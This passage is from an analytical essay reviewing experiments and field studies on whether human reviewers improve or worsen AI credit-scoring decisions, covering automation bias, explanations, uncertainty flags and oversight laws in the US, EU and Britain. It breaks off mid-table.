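Before he made his case against oversight mandates, Ben Green ran early experiments of this kind with Yiling Chen. For *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (2019), they asked online workers to predict whether borrowers would repay loans and whether defendants would break the terms of their release, sometimes with the help of a risk score. The score sometimes improved predictions. But participants could not judge the score's accuracy or their own, and they did not rely on the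 score more when it performed better. People who cannot tell when a score is wrong will override its correct predictions nearly as often as its errors. The participants were not lending professionals, so the results left open whether bank staff would do better.

### The European Commission's loan game

In the summer of 2023, the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, ran an experiment with 1,411 professionals in Italy and Germany (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). Of these, 705 worked in banking and the others in human resources. Each participant saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair to lend to or hire. One group chose without help, another had advice from a "fair" AI, and a third had advice from a "generic" AI that used gender and nationality.

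The applicants were 528 members of the public whom the researchers had recruited that February. For the lending task, each played a trust game. An applicant learned that a banker might later lend her 100 points, worth €4.30, which she would invest and turn into 300. She then said how many of the 300 she would send back, from none to all. The average was 108 points and the median 100, so the typical applicant chose to return the loan and keep the profit. For the hiring task, they added up as many rows of four numbers as they could in five minutes.

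Each banker received whatever one of her chosen borrowers had sent back. This averaged €4.40, and 48 bankers earned nothing beyond their participation fee because their borrower kept everything.

The researchers used the applicants' answers to train random forests, models that combine the results of many decision trees. The fair lending model used age, education, income and an "interview score" from a questionnaire about motivation and confidence, and it correctly classified 84.5% of applicants as good or bad borrowers. The generic model also used gender and nationality, and it classified 91.7% correctly. The researchers had split the applicants 30% to 70% between the two classes, so always predicting the larger class would have been right about 70% of the time. They did not test the models on a separate group of people, and they warn that the accuracy figures may be too high.

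Participants could see a lot of the AI's reasoning. Before choosing, they saw a table of the kinds of applicant it favoured. In the lending task, the generic AI treated being a man as highly important, a high income as moderately important and being German as slightly important. Participants then saw an overall grade for each applicant and a grade for each characteristic on a scale from −− to ++, so "Male" might be marked ++ and "Female" −−.

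The researchers told participants that relying on the generic AI might lead them to discriminate and that relying on the fair AI would not. A bank's reviewer would rarely get such a clear warning.

### Did participants follow the advice?

The same team's longer official report, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), gives separate results for the bankers. The table shows how many points the borrowers they chose repaid, and how many the borrowers recommended by the AI would have repaid.

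| Advice | Bankers | Repaid by chosen borrowers | Repaid by recommended borrowers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 225 | 109.1 | – |
| Fair AI | 239 | 107.2 | 114.9 |
| Generic AI | 241 | 109.8 | 119.8 |

Bankers with advice did no better than bankers without it. The average applicant repaid 108 points, so none of the three groups did clearly better than chance. They would have earned more by following every recommendation, but the models had an unfair advantage because they had been trained on the same 528 applicants.

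Accounts of the study differ on how much participants used the advice. In a conference abstract, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues wrote that participants followed it in 55% of cases. But *Fair decision-making* (2024), a Commission news article by the EU Policy Lab, said participants "largely ignored" it.

These two descriptions are compatible. Someone who ignored the AI and tossed a coin would agree with it half the time, so 55% is only five points above chance. Participants would reach 55% if they took the AI's advice in one choice out of ten and tossed a coin for the other nine. According to the longer report, 55% was the rate for the strongest recommendations, where the AI put one applicant two grades above the other, so "largely ignored" is the better description. The advice did have some effect, since a better grade made participants more likely to choose an applicant even after the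 researchers allowed for her other characteristics.

These participants do not seem to have picked out the AI's mistakes when they ignored its advice. The bankers with the generic AI received 109.8 points per loan. They would have received about 109 if they had reversed 45% of its recommendations at random, assuming that the applicants in their pairs were typical.

Participants also had little insight into their own behaviour. Gaudeul and colleagues found that people who said they had relied on the AI were no more likely to have followed it. Despite the warning about discrimination, people given the generic AI rated it no less fair than people given the fair AI rated theirs. Regulators should therefore not put much weight on what a bank's reviewers say about whether they check the model or whether they think it is fair.

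### What happened to bias

Without an AI, participants slightly favoured women. The report's estimates imply that when a man and a woman were otherwise alike, participants chose the woman about 54% of the time. Participants also tended to favour people from their own country. When an Italian and a German were otherwise alike, German participants chose the Italian about 44% of the time, and Italian participants did so about 51% of the time.

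These figures combine bankers with human resources staff. Bankers alone showed no significant preference by gender or nationality, but they did give more weight to income. So in the lending task there was no clear human bias for a fair AI to correct. The results on how AI advice changed bias also combine the two professions, and the effect on bankers alone could be different.

Participants with the generic AI chose men and Germans more often and Italians less often. The conference paper says that the generic AI replaced discrimination against men with discrimination against women. One passage of the longer report says only that it reduced discrimination against men, but the report also finds a new bias against women among male participants. The fair AI removed the preference for women but did not change German participants' bias against Italians.

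Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that human oversight does not prevent discrimination by a generic AI. Their bias results support a narrower claim, because the study compared people who had an AI with people who did not. Comparing the AI alone with the AI plus a reviewer would be more useful for judging a law that adds a reviewer to an automated system.

On that comparison, the reviewers may have helped. Suppose the generic AI would choose the man in 80% of mixed pairs. If reviewers follow it in one choice out of ten and choose at random in the rest, they choose the man only 53% of the time. This removes most of the AI's bias, but also most of its ability to find good borrowers. Choosing entirely at random would have much the same effect, and no legislature would consider that meaningful human review.

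The researchers also tested whether a fair AI could help a biased person discriminate more precisely. For example, a loan officer might pick a man over a woman unless she is at least two grades better. If she is one grade better and he has no model, he has to guess the gap, and he sometimes overestimates it and lends to her. With an accurate model he knows the gap, so he always picks the man. The researchers found no sign of this effect, as participants' stated preferences influenced their choices about as much with an AI as without one.

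### What the professionals said

After the experiment, the researchers interviewed 13 of the participants and held workshops with seven of them. Several interviewees saw their job as representing their employer, and some would accept a discriminatory recommendation if it fitted the company's strategy. One German finance professional said, "A bank is there to make money, not to help people." Another said her answer would depend on company policy.

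These interviews matter for laws that rely on a reviewer's conscience, because they suggest that some reviewers would accept a model that gives women lower scores if the bank seemed content with those scores. Others might object, but a sample of 13 volunteers is not enough to estimate how many.

Interviewees also wanted clearer guidance on when to override an AI. Some wanted more information about the applicant, such as marital status or type of housing. They thought they were better than an AI at judging how an applicant's circumstances fit together, but the experiment did not support this belief.

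Participants also complained that they never learned whether their decisions had been right. Finance professionals in the workshops said they would trust an AI more after seeing its recommendations succeed. A bank could give its reviewers this feedback on approved loans, but not on refusals.

### How far the results apply to real lending

A banker who always followed the generic AI could expect to earn only ten points, or about 43 cents, more than one who ignored it. A real loan officer has more reason to concentrate, and also more to fear from a default.

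The loan was also unlike a real one. Every borrower in the trust game could afford to repay in full, and none had to, so the game measured generosity or honesty rather than ability to pay. Income may be a poor predictor of those traits. A bank officer with years of experience reading payslips had little chance to use that experience.

Participants had to choose one applicant from each pair, whereas a bank can approve or refuse both. The experiment had no cutoff, and no recommendation took effect by default, so disagreeing with the AI took no more effort than agreeing. The low rate of agreement is therefore weak evidence that automation bias is rare in banks.

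Perhaps most important, the participants had no information about the applicants that the AI lacked. They could not ask about a missed payment or read a letter from an insurer. Under Donahue and colleagues' theory, reviewers can improve on a model only if they judge some kinds of case better than it does, and this design gave the participants few ways to do so.

The warning about discrimination may have made participants more suspicious of the generic AI than a bank's staff would be, yet they followed the generic AI about as often as the fair one. Reviewers who have to discover a model's bias themselves would probably find that bias even harder to resist.

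### Loan experiments with chatbots

Newer experiments suggest that people can also follow an AI too readily. In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025), participants judged loan applicants' creditworthiness from 11 facts, such as income, loan amount and whether the applicant had a credit history. They decided each case alone, then again with an AI's advice, so the researchers could see when the advice changed their minds. Some could explore the AI's reasoning on a dashboard, while others could ask a chatbot about it.

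Participants relied on the AI too much with both the dashboard and the chatbot, and more so when a large language model powered the chatbot. This result is almost the opposite of the Joint Research Centre's, so a regulator cannot assume that reviewers will always err in the same direction. The contrast does not show that chatbots are the reason, because the experiments differed in their participants, task, form of advice and other ways.

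Language models can also help. *From Text to Trust* (2025) tested an algorithm that chose which language-model analyses to show alongside an AI's recommendation. Participants predicted people's income and whether offenders would commit another crime. The selected analyses helped them decide more accurately and rely on the AI more appropriately. Neither task involved credit, so a bank would have to show that its selection algorithm worked on loan files before using this method.

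### Combining the experiments

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined the results of more than 100 experiments on a wide range of tasks. They compared the accuracy of people working with an AI against that of the people alone or the AI alone, whichever was more accurate.

On average, the combinations did modestly worse than the better of the two working alone. The difference was −0.23 standard deviations (Hedges' g), with a 95% confidence interval from −0.39 to −0.07. If performance follows a bell curve, the average combination would rank about 41st from the bottom among 100 results from the better one alone.

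Working together improved the results when people were better than the AI, but adding people made the results worse when the AI was better. A lender whose model predicts repayment better than its staff do should therefore expect worse results if staff review every file.

*AutoAnalysis* (2026) describes AI agents that update the average with very little human involvement, by searching for new experiments, extracting the results and recalculating. Among experiments that also tested the AI alone, they too estimated a loss, of 0.35 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.18 to 0.52). This interval overlaps with the earlier one, so the update does not show that combinations have become worse as AI has improved.

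By the same measure, the bankers in the Joint Research Centre's experiment did much worse than average. Their results were about 0.9 standard deviations worse than the generic AI's and about 0.6 worse than the fair AI's. The AI had been trained on the same applicants, which probably explains part of this gap.

### The hotline workers who resisted a faulty score

The best evidence that reviewers can catch errors comes from child protection. Staff at a hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect the county should investigate. In August 2016 they began seeing a score from 1 to 20 that estimated the risk to the children. If the estimated risk that a child would have to be removed from home was high enough, the system flagged the case for investigation, and staff needed a supervisor's approval to drop it.

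Some of the scores were wrong because a technical fault gave the model incorrect data, such as zeros in place of a family's real records. After the county found the fault, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) could compare the scores staff saw with the ones they should have seen. Their paper, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, covers 11,802 reports from January 2015 to December 2017.

Staff did pay attention to the score. They investigated about 45% of reports both before and after its introduction, but afterwards they chose more of the high-risk ones. They investigated 71% of the reports that a correct score would have flagged, up from 58% before the score was introduced.

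They also noticed when the score was too low. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher, compared with around 30% of the others. Later visits suggest this was good judgement, because social workers opened a case for more than half of the investigated families whose scores had been too low, but for only 15% of the other investigated families in that range.

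Hotline staff were worse at noticing scores that were too high. They dropped 43% of the cases that the system had flagged by mistake, but they also dropped 34% of flagged cases overall. Below the highest scores, De-Arteaga and colleagues found no such clear pattern for overestimated risk. This is discouraging for laws that require review of credit refusals, because a wrongly refused applicant is someone whose risk the model has overestimated.

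The score did not seem to worsen racial disparities. Once staff had the score, they investigated a slightly smaller share of reports about Black children and a slightly larger share of reports about white children. But the fault was not a racial bias in the model, so the study does not show whether staff would have noticed such a bias.

### Why the hotline staff did better

The hotline staff had information that the model lacked, because they had heard the call. They could also look up the family's records in the county's system and find a previous investigation even if the fault had wiped it from the model's data.

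The staff had also made these decisions for years without a score, so they knew how to read the records. De-Arteaga and colleagues think this experience may have helped, along with having time to look. They also point out that the tool displayed only a number. An explanation might have revealed the fault, but it might also have persuaded staff that they did not need to check the records. The researchers could not vary these conditions, so they cannot say which mattered most.

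A bank could give its reviewers similar advantages. If a fault makes the model treat an applicant's $6,000 card balance as zero, a reviewer who can see only the score cannot notice the error, but one who opens the credit bureau report can find the debt in a minute. The German analysts who decide one or two cases a day have this kind of access, while the front-desk staff who relay a red light mostly do not use it.

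Access to records would help less with a biased model, because a single file rarely reveals bias. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, the screen showed participants the bias directly, and they still followed the generic AI about as often as the fair one.

The hotline staff's experience may also be hard to preserve. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether workers hired after the hotline began using the score would be as good at spotting its errors. Banks have used credit scores for decades, so many of their reviewers may never have judged an application without one.

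## Experiments on training, explanations and warnings

Reviewers who have never judged an application without a score may need to learn how to question scores. Maryland's bill, Colorado's act and the EU's AI Act all call for trained reviewers, but no published experiment appears to have tested whether training helps loan reviewers catch more of a model's errors. The closest evidence comes from studies of members of the public judging loans and of other professions, mainly medicine.

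### Training

Green and Chen, in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, tested one simple form of training. In March 2019, 732 online workers each estimated the chance of default on 40 loans that Lending Club, an online lender, had made in 2015. Accuracy was 1 minus the squared difference between the prediction and the outcome, so a predicted risk of 20% scored 0.96 if the borrower repaid and 0.36 if the borrower defaulted.

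| What participants saw | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| The loan details only | 0.757 |
| The model's risk score, and the loan's real outcome after each prediction | 0.779 |
| The risk score | 0.802 |
| The risk score, after making their own prediction | 0.813 |
| (The risk score alone, without a person) | 0.823 |

The training showed people the real outcomes, and they did worse with it than with the risk score alone. After seeing their first outcome, many started to predict extremes, and predictions of 0% became 2.8 times as common. A loan either defaults or doesn't, so a single outcome is weak evidence of whether 20% was a good estimate. If the true risk is 20%, predicting 20% earns 0.84 on average and predicting 0% earns 0.80. Finance professionals in the Joint Research Centre's study had asked for feedback on their decisions, but a bank would probably do better to show them how 100 similar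 loans turned out.

Practice with the score was more useful. Participants who made their own prediction first averaged 0.799 on those initial predictions, almost as high as the average for participants who could see the score for the loan they were judging. They improved sharply after the first loan, but they may only have learned how often borrowers default (26% of the time in this sample), and they did not learn to spot the score's mistakes.

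Doctors with much longer training still followed bad advice. *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial of doctors in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the results. The 44 doctors each diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the researchers had put errors into three of the six recommendations. Those doctors scored 73.3% on average, compared with 84.9% for the others. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points.

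All the doctors in the trial were trained, so it cannot show how much the course helped, if at all. Those given flawed advice were misled and also went without good advice, so the gap reflects both effects. Still, the trial shows that a 20-hour course is not enough to stop flawed advice from misleading people.

Comparisons between groups suggest that expertise helps somewhat. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found US Military Academy cadets less prone to automation bias than the general public. It attributes this to their training, but cadets also differ from the public in many other ways. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), an experiment on teaching decisions, when the AI's suggestion was wrong, tutors gave a wrong answer 66% of the time and members of the public 75.5%. The difference was no longer significant when the AI gave written reasoning with its suggestion.

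People may also be less gullible at work than they appear in many experiments. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found four studies in which participants showed no automation bias, and all four gave experts a task that matched their jobs. Bank staff might therefore do better than online workers even without a training course.

Experience only partly protects reviewers from following wrong advice, however. The medical review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a test in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced radiologists and from 79.7% to 19.8% among the least experienced.

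The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that people's early experience of a system strongly shapes how they use it later. A course that opens with the model's successes could therefore make reviewers less alert, which is a reason to begin with known failures. These studies did not compare starting with failures to starting with successes. They also provide little evidence of how long any benefit lasts, since Green and Chen's participants worked in a single sitting and the Pakistani doctors for 75 minutes.

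The laws that ask for training do not require lenders to show that it works. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* points out that automation bias is the only psychological bias the AI Act names. A developer might use a checklist to try to meet its duty to keep overseers aware of this bias. *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) gives a sample item, which the Pakistani doctors could probably have ticked: the overseer "has been made aware of their tendency to overtrust outputs".

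### Explanations

An explanation beside a score might help a reviewer see where the model went wrong, or it might make the score more convincing. The experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* separated these effects. With plain advice, participants followed the AI when it was right or overrode it when it was wrong in 61.8% of trials. With explanations and a breakdown of the advice, the figure rose to 66.9%. It rose because participants followed the AI more often, not because they got better at telling good advice from bad. The AI was right 75% of the time, so a participant who always followed it would also have been right in 75% of trials.

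In Green and Chen's loan task, participants who saw an explanation of which facts had raised or lowered the predicted risk were not significantly more accurate than those who saw only the score. But they were the only group that relied more on the score when it was more accurate. Explanations had the opposite effect in a parallel task on releasing defendants before trial, so the loan result may not be dependable.

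Explanations can also make decisions less fair. In *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2023) had 350 Americans judge small loans from the website Prosper. The researchers invented a gender for each borrower and trained a model that was biased against women. For the applicants each participant saw, the model predicted on-time repayment for 60% of the men and 40% of the women. Some participants saw the applicant's gender, while others saw the applicant's college instead, and the model gave lower ratings to applicants from women's colleges. Some in each group also saw a bar chart of how much each fact had counted for or against the applicant.

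More participants said the model was unfair when the chart showed gender, but a chart showing the college instead made no difference to how fair they thought the model was. Participants who saw either chart approved fewer women than those who saw no chart. Some adopted the model's assessment of the colleges, and one wrote of an applicant from a women's college that she "didn't go to a good college".

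Participants therefore judged the model largely by whether its explanation mentioned gender. A lender could make a biased model look fair by replacing a protected characteristic with a proxy, and the explanation would help hide the bias. Goyal and colleagues also describe an experiment by Schoeffer and colleagues, which found that people saw the AI as less fair when explanations highlighted protected characteristics. People who saw it as less fair overrode it more, even where this made the combined human and AI decisions less fair. A credit reviewer who distrusts a model because its explanation mentions gender may likewise overturn the wrong decisions.

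Goyal and colleagues then told participants that the model approved too few women. They also told some of the participants who saw colleges which colleges had mostly female students. With both facts and the chart, participants approved more women and recognised the bias more often, but their accuracy fell by about one percentage point. Without the chart, they recognised the bias but did not make fairer decisions. Participants with the chart and both facts were still no fairer than those who had seen neither the chart nor the facts, so the warnings mostly undid the harm from the chart.

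Explanations raised measured accuracy, but the researchers had constructed the data so that women more often repaid late, which meant that agreeing with the bias counted as accurate. The researchers also counted "neutral" answers as agreement with the model, although some participants chose that answer after noticing the bias, so the results may understate how much people resisted. Throughout the experiment, people working with the model treated men and women more equally than the model did alone.

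Other kinds of explanation might work better. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), which reports an experiment on parole decisions, states the opposite conclusion in its title, but parole officers and lenders face different cases.

Colorado's act comes closest to requiring explanations for reviewers, because the reviewer must know the principal factors behind the output. It does not require lenders to warn reviewers when a model disadvantages a group. The legislature also dropped the assessments that might have revealed such a disadvantage, so lenders may not know about it.

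### Deciding first, pauses and justifications

The best procedure in Green and Chen's experiment was to have people predict the risk themselves before they saw the score. This raised their accuracy from 0.802 to 0.813, though the score alone was still slightly more accurate.

Deciding first may also reduce bias. The loan data did not include race, but the data on defendants did. Among people who simply saw the score, departures from it were harsher on Black defendants than on white ones, by 2.3 percentage points on average. Among those who decided first, the gap was 0.6 points. It is unknown whether the same would happen with loans.

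Psychologists call this kind of procedure a cognitive forcing function, a step that interrupts quick judgements and makes people think. *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (2024) lists two others, delaying the AI's recommendation and showing it only when the person asks. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), an experiment outside lending, such steps reduced over-reliance more than explanations did. The steps mostly helped people who enjoy demanding thinking, and a bank cannot assume that all its reviewers do.

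Participants also gave the lowest ratings to the steps that worked best. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) warns that too much interruption can overload people and make them perform worse. A bank whose reviewers must review 200 files an hour could not ask them for an independent judgement on each one.

Reviewers may also correct fewer errors if a bank makes them justify overrides but not agreement. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI and corrected fewer of its errors when a correction took extra work.

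Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *Unequal Uncertainty*, suggest that reviewers should record why they agree as well as why they disagree. They think this is probably the strongest safeguard against token review, but say researchers still need to find out which kinds of record improve decisions. Goyal and colleagues asked participants to explain some of their answers, whether or not they agreed with the model, and many still accepted the model's bias. Since everyone had to write explanations, the study cannot show whether people would have done worse without them.

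The trial with Pakistani doctors used planted errors to measure how well the doctors checked advice. Planted errors might also keep reviewers attentive, if they know that some files contain them. To test this, a bank could tell half its reviewers about the planted errors and compare how many real errors each half finds.

Colorado's act forbids reviewers from defaulting to the system's output, but neither it nor the AI Act requires lenders to use any of these procedures. Maryland's bill does not specify whether reviewers must decide before they see the algorithm's result.

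### Flags on uncertain predictions

A bank can also direct reviewers' attention to the model's least certain predictions. Sargeant and colleagues call this selective friction. The reviewer sees every prediction, and a yellow flag marks the uncertain ones. The alternative, selective abstention, hides uncertain predictions, so the reviewer decides those cases without them.

Both methods need a measure of uncertainty. Sargeant and colleagues use entropy, which for a predicted chance of default p is

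H = −p log₂(p) − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

Entropy is 0 when the model predicts default or repayment with 100% probability and 1 when it gives each a 50% probability. If the bank flags every prediction with an entropy of at least 0.8, it flags everyone whose predicted chance of default is between about 24% and 76%.

The flag suits the model in the paper, which approves anyone more likely to repay than to default, but it suits most lenders less well. If a default costs a bank $4,000 and a good loan earns it $400, the bank breaks even at a default risk of about 9%, where entropy is only 0.44. The flag would miss applicants near that point and mark ones the bank has good reason to refuse. Flagging predictions near the bank's own cutoff would work better, and a referral band already does roughly that.

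Entropy is also the same for an applicant with a long credit history and a real 40% risk as for one with almost no history, for whom 40% is little more than a guess. A reviewer can do more for the second applicant by asking for bank statements or proof of rent payments.

Sargeant and colleagues work through four things that can happen when a lender sees a flag. These are hypothetical cases, not experimental results.

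| Uncertain prediction | Lender's decision | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| High risk | Agrees and refuses | The lender passes on the model's bias despite the flag |
| Low risk | Overrides and refuses | Prejudice, or dislike of uncertainty, costs the applicant a loan |
| Low risk | Agrees and approves | The lender has not checked, and the borrower defaults |
| High risk | Overrides and approves | The lender may give such exceptions mainly to people who are already advantaged |

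They worry most about lenders refusing applicants the model would have approved. A prejudiced lender can cite the flag as a respectable reason to refuse, leaving the applicant worse off than if no person had been involved.

This can happen even if reviewers treat every flagged file alike, because groups with sparse or noisy credit records tend to receive more uncertain predictions. Suppose the model flags 300 of 1,000 recent immigrants but only 100 of 1,000 other applicants, and half of the flagged predictions in each group are approvals. Reviewers see a flag as a reason for caution, so they overturn 20% of the flagged approvals and 10% of the flagged refusals. The immigrants lose 30 loans and gain 15, a net loss of 15, while the other applicants lose ten and gain five, a net loss of five.

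Sargeant and colleagues cite a study by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang to support their concern, presenting it as evidence that most lenders' overrides are no better than random or favour advantaged groups. The study examined judges who set bail, so it is a reason to test lenders' overrides but does not show how lenders behave.

Hiding the prediction would not remove the reviewer's bias. Applicants with uncertain predictions would also wait longer and depend more on which loan officer they got, and these applicants would disproportionately come from groups with poor data. The officer would also lose useful information. In Green and Chen's loan task, people without the score were clearly less accurate than people with it, although the experiment did not separate uncertain cases from the rest.

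The two methods also differ under the Equality Act 2010, Britain's main law against discrimination. A lender may use a neutral rule that disadvantages a protected group only if the rule is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. Sargeant and colleagues argue that abstention is harder to defend because a lender could use a flag or recalibrate the model instead. They consider friction legally safer but leave open whether it leads to better decisions.

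The closest experimental test of flags comes from medicine. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 doctors with AI training six cases and access to ChatGPT's recommendations, three of which contained deliberate errors. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy and a traffic light for each recommendation. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other half (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

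The trial could not separate the effect of the traffic light from that of the general accuracy figure. The traffic light was probably more useful, since *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy* (He, Buijsman and Gadiraju, 2023) found that people who understood a system's accuracy better did not necessarily rely on it more sensibly. The light showed the average rating of three language models from different families, not ChatGPT's own uncertainty, so it worked more like a second opinion. A bank could do something similar by flagging applicants on whom two separately built credit models disagree.

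Neither Colorado's act nor the EU's AI Act requires a flag on individual predictions, although both expect the reviewer to understand the system's limitations. Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act does not require one either, but it might encourage lenders to add flags to avoid its safeguards for automated decisions, which include the applicant's right to contest a refusal. Sargeant and colleagues warn that a reviewer who sees a flag may count as meaningfully involved even if she always agrees with the model, and the lender would then no longer have to offer those safeguards.

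## Field evidence on whether loan officers improve on the model

Field studies take place inside lenders, where professional staff judge applicants and the lender later sees who repays. They avoid some weaknesses of the laboratory experiments, such as low stakes and little information about applicants. Staff improved on the model in some studies and did worse in others. The difference seems to depend largely on what staff knew about the borrower and what their employer rewarded.

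### Showing evaluators the model's reasons

*The Power of Disagreement* (2026), by Hongchang Wang, Yingjie Zhang and Tian Lu, reports a field experiment in which human evaluators worked with an algorithm to assess loan applications. The researchers created four versions of the task by varying how much the evaluators knew about each applicant and whether they could see the algorithm's reasons. According to Lu's summary of his research, *To Rehumanize A Dehumanized Process*, the evaluators first decided alone, then made a final decision after seeing the algorithm's recommendation.

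The final decisions were better than those of the evaluators alone or the algorithm alone, for both approvals and refusals. This is unusual, since Vaccaro and colleagues found that people working with an AI do slightly worse, on average, than the better of the person or the AI alone. The algorithm was already highly accurate, and Lu says in ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* that the gains came from a fairly small set of cases in which evaluators corrected its mistakes.

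Evaluators were good at finding these cases when the reasons the algorithm displayed contradicted each other. For example, a refusal might list both "very little debt" and "high monthly debt payments" among the main factors. An evaluator can see that one of those is probably wrong without being better than the algorithm at predicting default. When evaluators simply judged applicants differently from the algorithm, they overrode it more often, but the decisions did not improve. Very frequent disagreement made decisions worse.

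Showing evaluators the model's reasons helped when they had a lot of information about the applicant. When they had little, it reduced the benefit of human involvement, probably because they had too few facts to check the reasons against. Colorado's act requires reviewers to know the principal factors behind a model's output and to consider the relevant available evidence. This result suggests that lenders should not give reviewers the factors without the evidence.

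Lu also says that the evaluators reduced false rejections without significantly increasing false approvals. He gives no figures in the interview, so it is unclear whether the gain would cover the evaluators' pay. He also doesn't explain how his team knew which rejected applicants would have repaid. A lender can find out by approving everyone during the experiment, or by asking evaluators to judge old loans whose outcomes it already knows. But applicants for the old loans had all passed an earlier screening, so the evaluators never see the weakest applications that a bank's reviewer would face.

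Lu and Zhang, in *1 + 1 > 2*, report similar results from a major Asian microloan company. Human evaluators reduced defaults below the algorithm's level when they had both extensive information and explanations of the algorithm's output, but neither was enough alone. Having both seems to have led evaluators to reconsider the case and connect facts they had overlooked. The two experiments have similar designs and share two researchers, so a separate team should repeat them before legislators rely on them.

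Lu and other colleagues have also tested two kinds of instruction in microlending, in papers still under review. In one experiment, evaluators made more accurate decisions when prompted to consider the borrower's perspective and circumstances. In the other, evaluators who were told they had the main authority over the decision processed the information more deeply and felt more responsible, and their decisions were no worse. A lender could therefore make its reviewers feel more responsible without necessarily making their decisions more accurate.

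### A slider for trade credit

Suppliers often give businesses trade credit, meaning they deliver goods and let the business pay later. Costello, Down and Mehta (2019), in *Machine + Man*, ran an experiment with 428 suppliers on a platform called Credit2B. The platform's neural network predicted whether each customer would pay late, and gave the supplier a score and a recommended credit limit. The researchers gave a random half of the suppliers a slider to move the limit up or down "to incorporate your expertise and private information". The other half saw only the model's scores and limits.

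Among suppliers with the slider, the gap between the credit they gave and the amount the model recommended grew by 18% more than in the other group. They moved credit from some customers to others without lending more overall, and their increases were much larger on average than their cuts.

Their customers' later payment behaviour and credit scores also improved more than in the other group. But the improvement came only from private companies with neither public accounts nor social media. The slider made no detectable difference for public companies, or for private companies that used social media. Even in 2019, other data seem to have given the model much of the information a supplier had about small private firms, although bankers have traditionally thought that most such firms need a lender who knows them personally.

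When suppliers with the slider faced strong competition for a customer, they did worse on credit risk but won more future orders from that customer. A generous credit limit for a risky customer counts as a mistake under a model trained to predict late payment, but a supplier may accept some late payments in exchange for more sales. Before a lender compares its staff with a model, it has to decide whether the staff's goal matches the one the model was built for.

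Because Costello and colleagues assigned the slider at random, the differences probably result from the slider rather than from better suppliers choosing to use it. But suppliers without the slider could still depart from the recommended limit, so the experiment compared more discretion with less, not human review with full automation. The experiment was also fairly short, and Costello sat on Credit2B's advisory board. Trade credit usually has a much shorter term than a bank loan and no explicit interest rate.

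### Car loans: underwriters against an algorithm

The strongest evidence against human discretion comes from a randomised experiment in car lending. Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2025), in *Rise of the Machines*, found that loans underwritten by an algorithm made 10.2% more profit and had 6.8% lower default rates than those underwritten by people. The algorithm and the human underwriters did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans, so the algorithm's advantage came from the harder cases.

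This may still be compatible with the idea that lenders should send difficult cases to a person, because a case can be difficult for two reasons. The file may contain many facts that the lender has to combine, as with a borrower who has six other debts, and a model does this well. Or the file may lack an important fact that a person might discover by asking, such as that the applicant is living on severance pay until his pension starts.

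The underwriters also charged too little. Lenders compete for these loans in an auction, where a lower rate is more likely to win. In an earlier version of the paper, Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2020) found that human underwriters set interest rates 0.442 percentage points lower than the model did, after adjusting for the borrower's risk. On a $20,000 loan, that is about $88 less interest in the first year, ignoring repayments.

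A lower interest rate costs the lender money but helps the borrower, so a legislature might not object to it. A higher default rate hurts both. The experiment compared underwriters with an algorithm, so it does not show what would happen if the same underwriters reviewed the algorithm's recommendations.

### Officers with the final say

At a small-business lender in Zhejiang, China, loan officers made the lending decisions from 2016 to 2020, and an AI made them from 2021 to mid-2023. The company then combined the two, partly because regulators had capped its interest rates at 24%, so it could no longer offset high risk by charging more. It also wanted to lend to a wider range of small businesses, whose owners it could not judge as well from data.

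Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, studied 18,490 loans that 24 officers approved in 2024. Under the company's new system, the AI analyses more than 20,000 variables and recommends whether to approve the loan, and on what terms. The company randomly assigns the application to a loan officer, who meets online for about 30 minutes with the applicant and the employee who prepared the application. The officer makes the final decision and must record the reasons.

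| Average per loan | AI's recommendation | Officer's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of credit | 126,947 yuan | 161,846 yuan |
| Interest rate | 18.15% | 14.51% |
| Term | 16.6 months | 24.6 months |
| Profit | 12,109 yuan (estimated) | 13,153 yuan |

The officers often overrode the AI, which had recommended refusing 61% of the loans they approved. The company told the researchers that officers rarely refused someone the AI would have approved.

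On the researchers' main measure, the officers' changes added profit equal to 0.209% of the amount lent, or about 209 yuan on a loan of 100,000. But the changes reduced profit on about 43% of loans, so Chen and colleagues looked for circumstances in which officers did better or worse. They used the officers' written comments to identify soft information. The table converts the researchers' estimates into yuan per 100,000 lent.

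| Circumstance | Share of loans | Difference in officers' contribution |
|---|---|---|
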